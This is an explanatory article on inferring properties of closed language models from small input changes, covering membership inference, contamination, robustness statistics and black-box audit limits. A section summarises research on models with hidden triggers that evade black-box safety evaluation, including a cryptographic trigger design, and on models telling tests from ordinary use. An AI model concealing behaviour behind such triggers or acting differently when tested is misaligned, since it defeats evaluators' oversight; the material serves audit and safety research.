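# Inferring the properties of closed AI models from their responses to small input changes

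## What an outsider can change, observe and infer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts while training the program on a large body of text. Some developers publish their weights, and a few also publish the training text. A model is *closed* if outsiders can send it text and get text back but cannot inspect its weights or training data. The main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

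An author may wonder whether a company trained a model on her book. A hospital may ask whether a model's high exam score reflects skill or earlier exposure to the exam, and whether its answers stay correct when staff word questions in their own way. A researcher who pays for a named model may suspect that the company has quietly replaced it. Companies seldom settle such questions, so outsiders experiment. They make a small deliberate change to an input, called a *perturbation*, and infer the model's properties from how its output changes.

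### What the interface returns

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. For a text of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} f(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

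Here $f(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after all the tokens before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so researchers usually take the average of the logarithms:

$$LL(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log f(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and the average is −0.80. An average nearer zero means that the model gave the tokens higher probabilities. Many tests of whether a text was in the training data start from this average, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to other text.

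The *temperature* τ controls how random the draw is. The model divides every logit by τ before it computes the probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1, 0.73 at τ = 2 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5. When τ is near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit.

Interfaces differ in how much of this they reveal. Some return log-probabilities for several candidate tokens at each step, some only for the token the model chose, and some return only text (*text-only access*). With text-only access, an outsider must estimate probabilities by repeating a query and counting the replies. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, did this one word at a time. They submitted a text up to a given word and recorded the first word of the reply. They drew 100 replies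 per word in most of their tests on open models, but only 10 on the benchmark that included closed models, to limit the cost. A word that the model would choose 3% of the time is missing from about three in four sets of 10 replies. To reduce this problem, they gave partial credit to replies with similar meanings, which makes the estimate steadier but means that it no longer reflects only the probability of the exact word.

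The main providers now reveal less than they once did. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to get log-probabilities for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. By August 2026, newer models no longer returned them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 too.

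What OpenAI lets customers change and observe depends on the model. Its general reference page, *Create chat completion*, still documents log-probabilities, a temperature between 0 and 2, and a "logit bias" that raises or lowers the scores of tokens the customer chooses, but it warns that support differs by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out temperature and log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, so customers can still get log-probabilities from those three.

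The sample response in Anthropic's *Messages examples* has fields for the text, the reason the model stopped and the token counts, but none for probabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that developers should leave out the temperature setting and that the interface rejects any request that prefills the model's answer, meaning that it supplies the opening words. Prefilling was a convenient way to make a chat model continue a given text from an exact point. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in either model, though the model may answer some requests without it. They cannot switch it off in Claude Opus 5.5 either, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that the interface omits the reasoning text by default and may decline requests to reproduce it.

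*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that current interfaces provide at least one log-probability per generated token. Under these restrictions, even that can no longer be assumed for GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 series. Anyone can still time a response, and the paper uses the delay before the first token to estimate a model's size, though the delay also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

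Hidden reasoning causes a separate difficulty because the model writes text before its visible answer that the outsider cannot read and that may differ between runs. Counting the first words of visible answers then measures what the model writes after reasoning, which may not match the probabilities it would give for the word immediately after the input.

### Kinds of change and kinds of robustness

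Suppose a published test contains this question: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45 the same day. How long is the journey?" The answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. The question could be reworded as "How much time does a train need if it departs at 14:10 and gets in at 16:45 that day?" This is a *meaning-preserving change*, since the correct answer stays the same. Moving the arrival to 17:05 is a *task-altering change*, since the correct answer becomes 2 hours 55 minutes.

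Failures after the two kinds of change support different inferences. If a model fails after a rewording, it depends in some way on the question's surface form, but the failure doesn't show why. If it answers "2 hours 35 minutes" to the altered question, that suggests it is recalling the published answer to the original, because an arithmetic mistake would seldom produce exactly that figure. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a rewording can keep the answer and still make the question harder, for instance by burying the departure time in a long sentence.

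Robustness also has two meanings. *Average robustness* is the share of perturbations, drawn from a stated distribution, that leave the output acceptable. If a paraphrasing program produces 1,000 rewordings of the train question and the model answers 970 correctly, its average robustness to that program's rewordings is about 97%. A model has *worst-case robustness* if no perturbation within a stated limit makes the output unacceptable. If the limit is "any rewording of at most 40 words" and one of the 30 failures falls within it, the model lacks worst-case robustness under that limit, whatever its average robustness. One valid failure is enough to disprove worst-case robustness, but successes only make an undiscovered failure less likely, by an amount that depends on the number and choice of queries.

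### From a response to a property

Inferences about robustness, training data and architecture share a common form. The outsider picks a property, such as "the developer trained the model on this text", and a perturbation to which models with and without that property should respond differently. The outsider writes down both expected responses before measuring, then measures, and compares the result with a *reference distribution*: the results of the same procedure where the property is absent. In symbols, a response $R$ supports a property $H$ to the extent that

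$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

exceeds 1. The denominator is usually the hard part, because "not $H$" covers every other reason why the response might occur.

Niu and colleagues' method fits this form, with a block of other text placed before the text under test as the perturbation. If that block comes from outside the training data, the likelihood of a text the model trained on tends to fall further than that of a text it did not train on. They turn the shift into a score and classify the text as training data when the score passes a threshold. A large shift is weak evidence unless one knows how large the shift usually is for texts the model never saw.

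### Six failures in ten rewordings

In the train example, the model answers the published wording correctly but fails 6 of 10 rewordings. At least four explanations could account for this result. The model may have memorised the question. It may be brittle in general, losing accuracy on any question when the phrasing changes. The rewordings may be flawed. For example, "leaves at ten past two and arrives at a quarter to five" no longer makes clear whether both times fall in the afternoon. Or the model may solve this question only some of the time in any wording, and have got the published version right by luck.

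Chance alone can make a model look sensitive to rewording. A model that solves a question half the time, regardless of wording, will fail six or more of ten rewordings in 38% of trials. For a model that solves it nine times in ten, this happens about once in 6,800 trials. Testers cannot distinguish these two models from a single correct answer to the original question. They often make the problem worse by starting with questions the model got right. Some of those answers were lucky, so accuracy will drop when the questions are asked again, even with the same wording. Testers also cannot always turn off the randomness. The newest models do not accept a temperature setting, and OpenAI has deprecated the "seed" parameter, which made repeated outputs more alike but never guaranteed identical ones.

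Each pair of explanations calls for a further query that would come out differently under the two.

| Rival explanations | Further query | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording or general brittleness | Reword unpublished questions of the same kind and difficulty | Brittleness: accuracy falls there too. Memorised wording: rewording makes little difference there |
| Memorised wording or flawed rewordings | Have two people solve each rewording unaided, repair the faulty ones and resubmit them | Flaws: the model now succeeds. Memorised wording: it still fails |
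| Memorised wording or sampling noise | Submit the original wording 20 times | Memorised wording: correct almost every time. Noise: correct about as often as on the rewordings |
| General brittleness or flawed rewordings | Write ten new rewordings and keep only those that two people solve to the published answer | Brittleness: failures continue. Flaws: failures largely stop |
| General brittleness or sampling noise | Submit every rewording 20 times | Brittleness: some wordings nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. Noise: all succeed at a similar rate |
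| Flawed rewordings or sampling noise | Submit the six failed rewordings 20 times each | Flaws: the faulty ones keep failing. Noise: each succeeds some of the time |

Repeating all eleven wordings 20 times takes 220 queries, which costs little for a short question. A model with a 50% chance of getting the original right would do so 20 times in a row in only about one in a million such runs, so 20 correct answers practically rules out luck. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Two of the six failures may come from faulty rewordings and the other four from brittleness.

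An outsider can test several rival explanations at once with a reference distribution. For example, they could take 100 unpublished questions of the same kind that the model answered correctly the first time, and reword each ten times by the same procedure. Noise, brittleness and careless rewording would affect these questions as much as the published one. If 30 of the 100 show six or more failures, the train question's result is unremarkable. If only one does, memorisation becomes a serious candidate, provided that the unpublished questions are a fair match and a person has checked the train question's ten rewordings. Passing all ten rewordings would not rule out memorisation, because the model could have met the question in many phrasings during training.

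### Error rates

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text or record was in its training data. Items that were in the data are *members*, and all others are *non-members*. A benchmark is a published set of questions for comparing models, and *contamination* is the presence of its test items in the training data. Contamination does not imply memorisation, because a model may still work out the answer to the train question each time even if the question appeared once in its training data.

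A membership test gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. Its *true positive rate* is the share of members it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is informative alone. The *AUC* summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

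A test with a good AUC can still perform poorly when few false positives are allowed. Niu and colleagues compared their method with SimMIA, an earlier text-only method by Yi and Li, using passages of 128 tokens and the open model OPT-6.7B. The AUCs were close, at 0.872 for their method and 0.855 for a variant of SimMIA. With thresholds set to falsely flag 5% of non-members, their method caught 49.0% of members and SimMIA caught 14.4%. The second comparison matters far more to anyone who intends to accuse a company of using a particular book.

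How far to trust a flag also depends on what share of the candidate texts are members. Suppose a test correctly flags 49% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If half of the candidate texts are members, about 91% of flags are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 texts are members, the test flags 49 members and 495 non-members, so about 9% of flags are correct.

### Ground truth, and the step from open to closed models

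Computing a method's error rate requires *ground truth*, which is independent knowledge of the property being inferred. Published weights provide this for a model's architecture, but establishing which examples were in the training data (membership) requires the developer to publish that data too, or someone to train a model on data they chose. Researchers therefore usually develop a method on open models, where they can count its mistakes, before applying it to closed ones.

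This step assumes that the property leaves the same trace in open and closed models, but results from open models are a reason for caution. On one benchmark of 120 presumed members and 120 presumed non-members, Niu and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.890 for the open model Pythia-6.9B and 0.659 for another, Qwen3-8B-Base. Differences in training could explain the gap, as could membership labels that are more accurate for one model than the other. Ellis and colleagues found that a single formula linked response time to size fairly well for most of the open models they timed, but the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different one. The models they timed had at most 30 billion parameters, so applying the formula to a much larger closed model would be extrapolation.

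A threshold set on an open model can also give a different false positive rate on a closed product because their interfaces differ. Researchers who run an open model themselves control its temperature and see its probabilities, while a closed product may add hidden instructions, filters or reasoning. Outsiders can partly check the closed model's false positive rate using texts written after its release, which cannot have been in its training data, though newer texts may also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. They have no equally simple check for the true positive rate, since they can rarely be sure that a given text was in the training data.

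Finally, the closed model has to stay available and unchanged long enough for others to repeat the measurement. Niu and colleagues published results for GPT-5-Chat in September 2026. OpenAI's reference page lists July 23, 2026 as the announced shutdown date for "gpt-5-chat-latest", apparently the same model.

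## Mathematical results on what queries can establish

If a closed model stays available and unchanged while an outsider queries it, the outsider can estimate some of its properties with a known margin of error, whatever its internal structure. Other properties cannot be established with any practical number of queries unless the outsider knows something more about the model. The main distinction is between claims about a share of inputs, which can be estimated this way, and claims about every input, which generally cannot be established without that extra knowledge.

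### Estimating a share

Average robustness is a share, so random sampling can estimate it. The tester draws $m$ perturbations independently from the stated distribution and scores each output 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the observed average $\bar Z$ is likely to stray from the true share $\mu$:

$$P(|\bar Z-\mu|>t)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

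For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.05, so $m=\ln(40)/(2t^2)$. An error $t$ of 2 percentage points ($t=0.02$) takes 4,612 queries, and an error of 1 point takes four times as many. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible perturbations.

For the 97% in the train example, measured on 1,000 rewordings, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points either way. The margin is this wide because the inequality has to hold even for a true share of 50%, where results vary most. Methods that use the observed share narrow it to about 1 point.

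A tester who sees no failures can bound the failure rate more tightly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $m$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^m$. For $p$ = 0.1% and $m$ = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so after 3,000 trials with no failures the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

These figures assume independent draws, and testers can easily violate that assumption. Someone who writes 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions has 3,000 results but only 30 questions. If the model always passes or fails every wording of a question together, the 3,000 results provide no more evidence than 30 would. Even if the model never fails, the test then shows only that it fails on fewer than about 9.5% of such questions. The figures also depend on accurate grading, since any failure the grader misses counts as a success.

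### Why the worst case stays open

A 20-word question in which each word has five acceptable versions, including the original, has $5^{20}$ wordings, or about 95 trillion. If the model fails on 0.1% of them, or 95 billion, a tester who draws 3,000 at random still has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Three million random draws without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million. That would still allow up to 95 million failing wordings, any one of which would rule out worst-case robustness.

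Hoeffding's inequality also cannot rule out a rare failure. It limits the error in an average, and one bad wording among 95 trillion hardly changes the average. For any list of queries that omits some permitted input, there are two possible models that answer the whole list identically, although one of them fails on the omitted input. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what kind of function the model computes, because their answers are the same.

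In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculate how knowledge about a model affects the number of queries an auditor needs. The auditor tests whether the model's decision depends on one feature, such as a loan applicant's postcode, by submitting pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. An auditor who knows nothing about the model has to draw pairs at random. If one pair in 1,000 produces two different decisions, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

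Suppose that the model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, and that the company attaches to each decision the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. One query is then enough to tell whether a feature matters. The change from the original input to the attached one runs parallel to the weights, so the feature matters exactly when the two inputs differ in it. Nobody can describe a large language model this simply, and companies do not supply exact explanations of this kind with their answers.

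### A failure behind a rare condition

Random sampling is least useful when failures are rare in the test but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyses a model that behaves safely unless the input meets a hidden condition, the trigger. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average harm in actual use, where harm is measured from 0 to 1. A share $\varepsilon$ of the evaluator's inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of inputs in use meet the trigger condition. $L$ is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger.

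A passive evaluator draws $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models described below, the average error of any estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs whenever the trigger is absent. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the queries activates the trigger, and the evaluator sees the same answers from both models. The harm the two models do in use differs by at least $\delta L$, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that. If both models are equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

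Suppose one test input in a million meets the condition, half of the inputs the model receives in use also do, and $L$ is 1. After 100,000 queries, the error is still at least 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, even though the evaluator will probably have seen no failures.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. To remove that advantage, Srivastava picks the triggering inputs at random, so earlier answers don't help the evaluator find them. The chance that any of $m$ queries hits the trigger is then at most $m\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance for a single query. For 100,000 queries and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the bound is 10%.

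The resulting bound on the error, $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, is only about 0.0000002 with these numbers. The lottery applies equally to inputs in use and test inputs, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in the test and does little harm there. The theorem therefore establishes that clever questioning does not help to find such a trigger, but not that a large risk can stay hidden from an adaptive evaluator.

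Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a version in which the trigger is a pair of codes that match under a secret function. Someone who holds the key can make every input in use a trigger, while an evaluator without it has practically no chance of producing one. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

The number of random queries needed to meet the condition at least once follows from simple arithmetic. The chance of missing it every time is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To keep that chance below $\eta$, it is enough that

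$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $\eta$ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,996 queries. Srivastava calls this number a requirement, but the proof shows only that it suffices. The exact minimum is 2,995, only one fewer. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and the same $\eta$, the formula gives about 3 million queries, which would take 35 days at one per second. In a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a condition that rare would occur about 100 times daily.

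### Whether the evaluator can guess the condition

The figure of 3 million assumes that the evaluator has no idea what to look for. Yet $\varepsilon$ depends on the choice of test inputs as much as on the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test in snow, which raises $\varepsilon$ to 1. If an evaluator can list 1,000 candidate conditions, the right one is among them, and the model always fails when an input meets it, then 1,000 queries can replace the 3 million. The cryptographic result has the same limitation, as Srivastava acknowledges, because an evaluator who can compute the secret function can build triggers at will. So the bounds matter most for conditions that no evaluator would think of, such as a secret phrase planted during training.

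Srivastava also assumes perfect concealment. In the lottery construction, changing one word of a triggering input usually takes it out of the trigger set, and the model responds normally to the changed input, so small perturbations reveal nothing. A model that learned its bad behaviour from examples might well show traces of it on similar inputs, which an adaptive evaluator could follow. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models hide behaviour in this way, so experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

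Another assumption that favours the evaluator is that every triggered input produces a recognisable failure. If only half of them do, the evaluator needs 6 million queries instead of 3 million.

The condition could also be that the input does not look like a test. An evaluator can easily guess this condition but will find it hard to meet, because the queries have to pass for ordinary use. Published evaluations indicate that current models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though they do not necessarily behave differently as a result. If a model does behave differently, sending more queries of the same artificial kind does not solve the problem, since $\varepsilon$ may be close to zero for all of them.

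### Searching for failures

An attacker who searches for failures can often do better than one who samples at random. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many queries this search takes for binary classifiers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. After $q$ yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every input, each within a set distance.

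The query-limited attacker's success is judged against what an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could do. If that attacker could cause errors on 40% of inputs, the query-limited attacker has to cause errors on at least 20%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, $q$, with which some attacker can do this for 99% of the training sets that might have been drawn.

A counting argument gives a lower bound. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Let $s$ be the largest share of the possible classifiers against which any single plan works. Then $2^q s$ must be at least 0.99, so

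$$q\ge\log_2\frac{0.99}{s}$$

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. This lower bound rises as training produces more varied classifiers.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a simple task with data along two parallel lines, the number of queries needed for an attack must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, because knowing the class boundary in one place is little help in finding it elsewhere. For a type of neural network on another artificial task, the number grows with the dimension of the data. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far easier to attack than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

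A classifier can therefore resist every attacker limited to 1,000 queries and still fail badly against one who has its weights, so a failed attack through the interface is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. However, the lower bounds apply to attack strategies that work across many inputs, and finding one bad input may take far fewer queries. No one has shown that the bounds extend from these toy tasks to models that generate text.

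### Companies that change the model or the answers

The results so far assume that the company answers honestly and leaves the model alone. Research on fairness audits has gone furthest in dropping these assumptions. It mostly uses the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision:

$$\mu(h)=P(h(X)=1\mid A=1)-P(h(X)=1\mid A=0)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $X$ a person's data and $A$ the group. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), this is the easiest fairness measure for a company to manipulate, because it depends only on the decisions, not on their accuracy for each group.

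Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then installs a different model. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's earlier queries, since the auditor could repeat them, but it can answer any other query differently. Suppose that one group has 20,000 members, and the auditor queries a random 10,000 of them. The model approves 30%, which is an accurate estimate for the whole group. If the company then switches to a model that repeats those 10,000 decisions and refuses everyone else, the group's approval rate falls to 15%. If the new model approves everyone else instead, the rate rises to 65%.

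Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen tolerance for every model that the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. To meet that standard, the auditor must know which family of models the company draws from. For example, if the auditor knows that the company approves everyone above some income, and there are a million possible cut-offs, 20 queries are enough to find the right one by repeatedly halving the range. The company then can't change the cut-off without contradicting an answer it has given.

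Yan and Zhang's general method works on the same principle. The auditor keeps a list of all models in the family that fit the answers so far, and chooses each query to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case. Once the gaps of all the remaining models lie within twice the tolerance of one another, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint of their range. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. Working out the best query is infeasible for large families, so they also give a randomised method that is easier to run but needs somewhat more queries.

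Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examine families so flexible that they can produce any pattern of decisions. An answer about one person then reveals nothing about the next. If the auditor has queried shares $s_1$ and $s_0$ of the two groups, the range of gaps still open to the company is exactly

$$2-(s_1+s_0)$$

Before the audit, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Querying a tenth of each group narrows the range only to 1.8. The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor queries, so random sampling does as well as any other way of choosing people.

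Godinot and colleagues extend this conclusion to models that can fit any answers on a limited set of inputs and stay accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. Support for this extension is weaker because they prove only a lower limit on the range, not its exact size. In experiments on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people, they audited 10% of the records. The range stayed close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets, but it was small for simple models on the larger datasets.

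The finding that no auditor beats random sampling applies only to guarantees about a model that the company might install later. Random sampling measures the present model's gap accurately, and a fresh random sample after the switch would measure the new model's gap just as well. Well-chosen queries can be much better than random ones at finding failures in the present model. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions over a finite set of people, so it applies to a chatbot only by analogy.

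In both of these papers, the company answers truthfully while the audit is running. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) lets the company falsify answers and also limits what the auditor sees. Each query consists of one person from every group, and with two groups the company returns only the difference between the two decisions (1, 0 or −1). The average of these differences over random pairs equals the demographic parity gap, so the auditor can measure the gap without learning individual decisions that would help someone copy the model. The auditor uses the answers to learn a "bias probe", a function that predicts the differences and shows which kinds of people they are largest for.

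To deal with falsified answers, the auditor replaces each query with $R$ queries about similar people and takes the most common answer. Ajarra and Basu assume that the company falsifies any given answer with probability at most $p$, which is below one half, and that a similar person would have received a different honest answer with probability at most $\rho$. Their number of repetitions is

$$R=\left\lceil\frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\eta}\right\rceil,\qquad \beta=p+\rho-p\rho$$

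where $N$ is the number of queries an honest company would require and $\eta$ the permitted chance of error. With $N$ = 1,000, $\eta$ = 0.05 and $\rho$ = 0, each query takes 34 repetitions if the company falsifies a tenth of its answers and 530 if it falsifies four tenths. In a test on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, a falsification rate of 0.4 raised the average error in the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021 over five runs. A method that first reconstructs the model went from no error to 0.074.

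The protection holds only under demanding conditions. $\beta$ has to be below one half, and a $p$ below one half does not guarantee this, although Ajarra and Basu treat it as if it did. When $p$ and $\rho$ are both 0.4, for example, $\beta$ is 0.64. Assuming a small $\rho$ means assuming that the model is robust on average to small changes in a person's data, which the auditor may not know. The theorem also does not cover a company that recognises the audit and falsifies most of its answers.

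### Whether query access is enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the kind outsiders have to a closed model. White-box access, which adds the model's inner workings, including its weights, lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal computations and train it further to see what behaviour emerges. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, deployment details and the company's own test results.

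Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, which they think balances the needs of the audit against concerns such as trade secrets and data privacy. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, by analogy with legal procedure. The auditor gathers evidence against a stated presumption, and how much further access to grant depends on what the auditor has to show.

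The two papers contradict each other less than their titles and conclusions suggest, because Cen and Alur do not claim that queries can settle every question, and Casper and colleagues do not deny that queries can prove a violation. For example, an auditor without access to a lender's model weights can use a few thousand random queries per group to establish, with a known error rate, that the model approves one group 10 percentage points more often than another. The permutation test for whole training datasets also starts from a presumption of innocence and controls the rate of false accusations.

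Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access an audit should start with and who has to justify a departure from that. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and think a request for more should follow from the claim being tested. Casper and colleagues consider an audit with only black-box access too weak to be rigorous, and think technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risks of deeper access small. The disagreement matters most when the tests find nothing. A clean result leaves a presumption of compliance in place, but if the company has to show that no dangerous condition exists, 3,000 or even 3 million clean answers fall far short.

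The theorems support part of the case for deeper access. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. Srivastava proves that an evaluator with access to a model's internals can estimate its harm in use, but this result is weaker support than it looks because it assumes a detector that already detects the hidden condition from those internals with better than chance accuracy. The proof also gives the evaluator a sample of inputs from actual use, which the black-box evaluator never gets.

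With such a sample, a black-box evaluator could use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the average harm to within 5 points from 738 queries. Srivastava's formula gives about 39,500 inputs from use, and as many test inputs, even with a perfect detector. Fewer might be enough in either case, so the comparison is rough. Still, in this model of the problem, the evaluator's difficulty comes from not knowing what real inputs look like. Records of real use fall under outside-the-box access, and an auditor could learn from them which conditions to test without seeing the weights.

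## Experiments on single texts and records with known membership

Random sampling estimates the share of inputs that have some property, so it cannot alone establish whether a particular item was in the training data. An outsider also has to know how training on an item changes the model's responses to that item and to slightly altered copies of it. Researchers have measured these changes in models whose training data is known.

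### Why training can make a model more stable

Training lowers the model's *loss* on its training items. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a text, it is the negative average log-probability, $\mathcal L(x)=-LL(x)$. A model trained repeatedly on a small dataset also fits accidental details of individual items, which is called *overfitting*, and then predicts those items better than new ones of the same kind.

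The effect on stability is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. One can picture the inputs as points in space, with a *decision boundary* wherever the label changes. As training raises the model's confidence in a training item's label, it tends to move the boundary away from that item, so only a larger perturbation will change the label.

For logistic regression, a simple two-label classifier, the link between confidence and distance is exact. The model's confidence is $h(x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The distance from an input to the boundary is

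$$\frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2, an input with a confidence of 0.88 lies about 1 unit from the boundary, and one with 0.98 lies about 2 units away. Someone who sees only labels can therefore recover the confidence by measuring how far the input has to move before its label changes. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues proposed that a similar relationship holds for deep neural networks and built membership tests on it.

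### Label-only tests on classifiers

The simplest label-only test uses one query. It calls an item a member if the model labels it correctly and a non-member otherwise. If half of the candidates are members, the test's accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}}-\text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

where the two terms are the model's accuracy on training items and on new ones. A useful perturbation test has to beat this baseline, called the gap attack.

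One way to do so is to count how many altered copies of an image keep the correct label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues rotated images by up to 15 degrees or shifted them by a few pixels. They also trained their own model, called a *shadow model*, on similar data. Because they knew its members, they could use it to learn which patterns of right and wrong labels indicate membership. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack beat the baseline with rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and with shifts of 1 or 2 pixels. Smaller changes seldom altered any label, and larger ones altered the labels of members and non-members alike.

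The other way is to search for the boundary. The search starts from an input that the model labels differently from the item under test, then moves along the boundary to look for the point closest to the item. If the distance from the item to that point exceeds a threshold set on the shadow model, the test classifies the item as a member. A version that needs fewer queries adds random noise to many copies of the item and uses the share that keep their label, a measure of average robustness, as the membership score.

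The table gives accuracies on balanced sets of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. The label-only column shows results from boundary search for the two image datasets, and from the noise test with 10,000 queries per item for the rest.

| Dataset | Training items | Gap attack | Test using confidence scores | Label-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
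| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas (hospital records) | 10,000 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 10,000 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 1,600 | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 10,000 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Labels alone were nearly as informative as full confidence scores, but the gap attack alone achieved much of this success. Its 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones. Few developers would release a model that overfitted this much. On Adult, where the model overfitted much less, the noise test did not improve on the gap attack.

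Boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per image on CIFAR-10 to match the best test that used confidence scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the price of that many queries at about $0.25. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise test did better than boundary search.

These results exposed a weakness in a popular kind of defence. MemGuard, for example, adds carefully chosen noise to the confidence scores. This cut the accuracy of the confidence-based test to 50% on every dataset in the table for which Choquette-Choo and colleagues report a clear figure. The label-only results stayed the same because MemGuard never changes the label with the highest score. Earlier evaluations missed the weakness because they used only tests designed for undefended scores.

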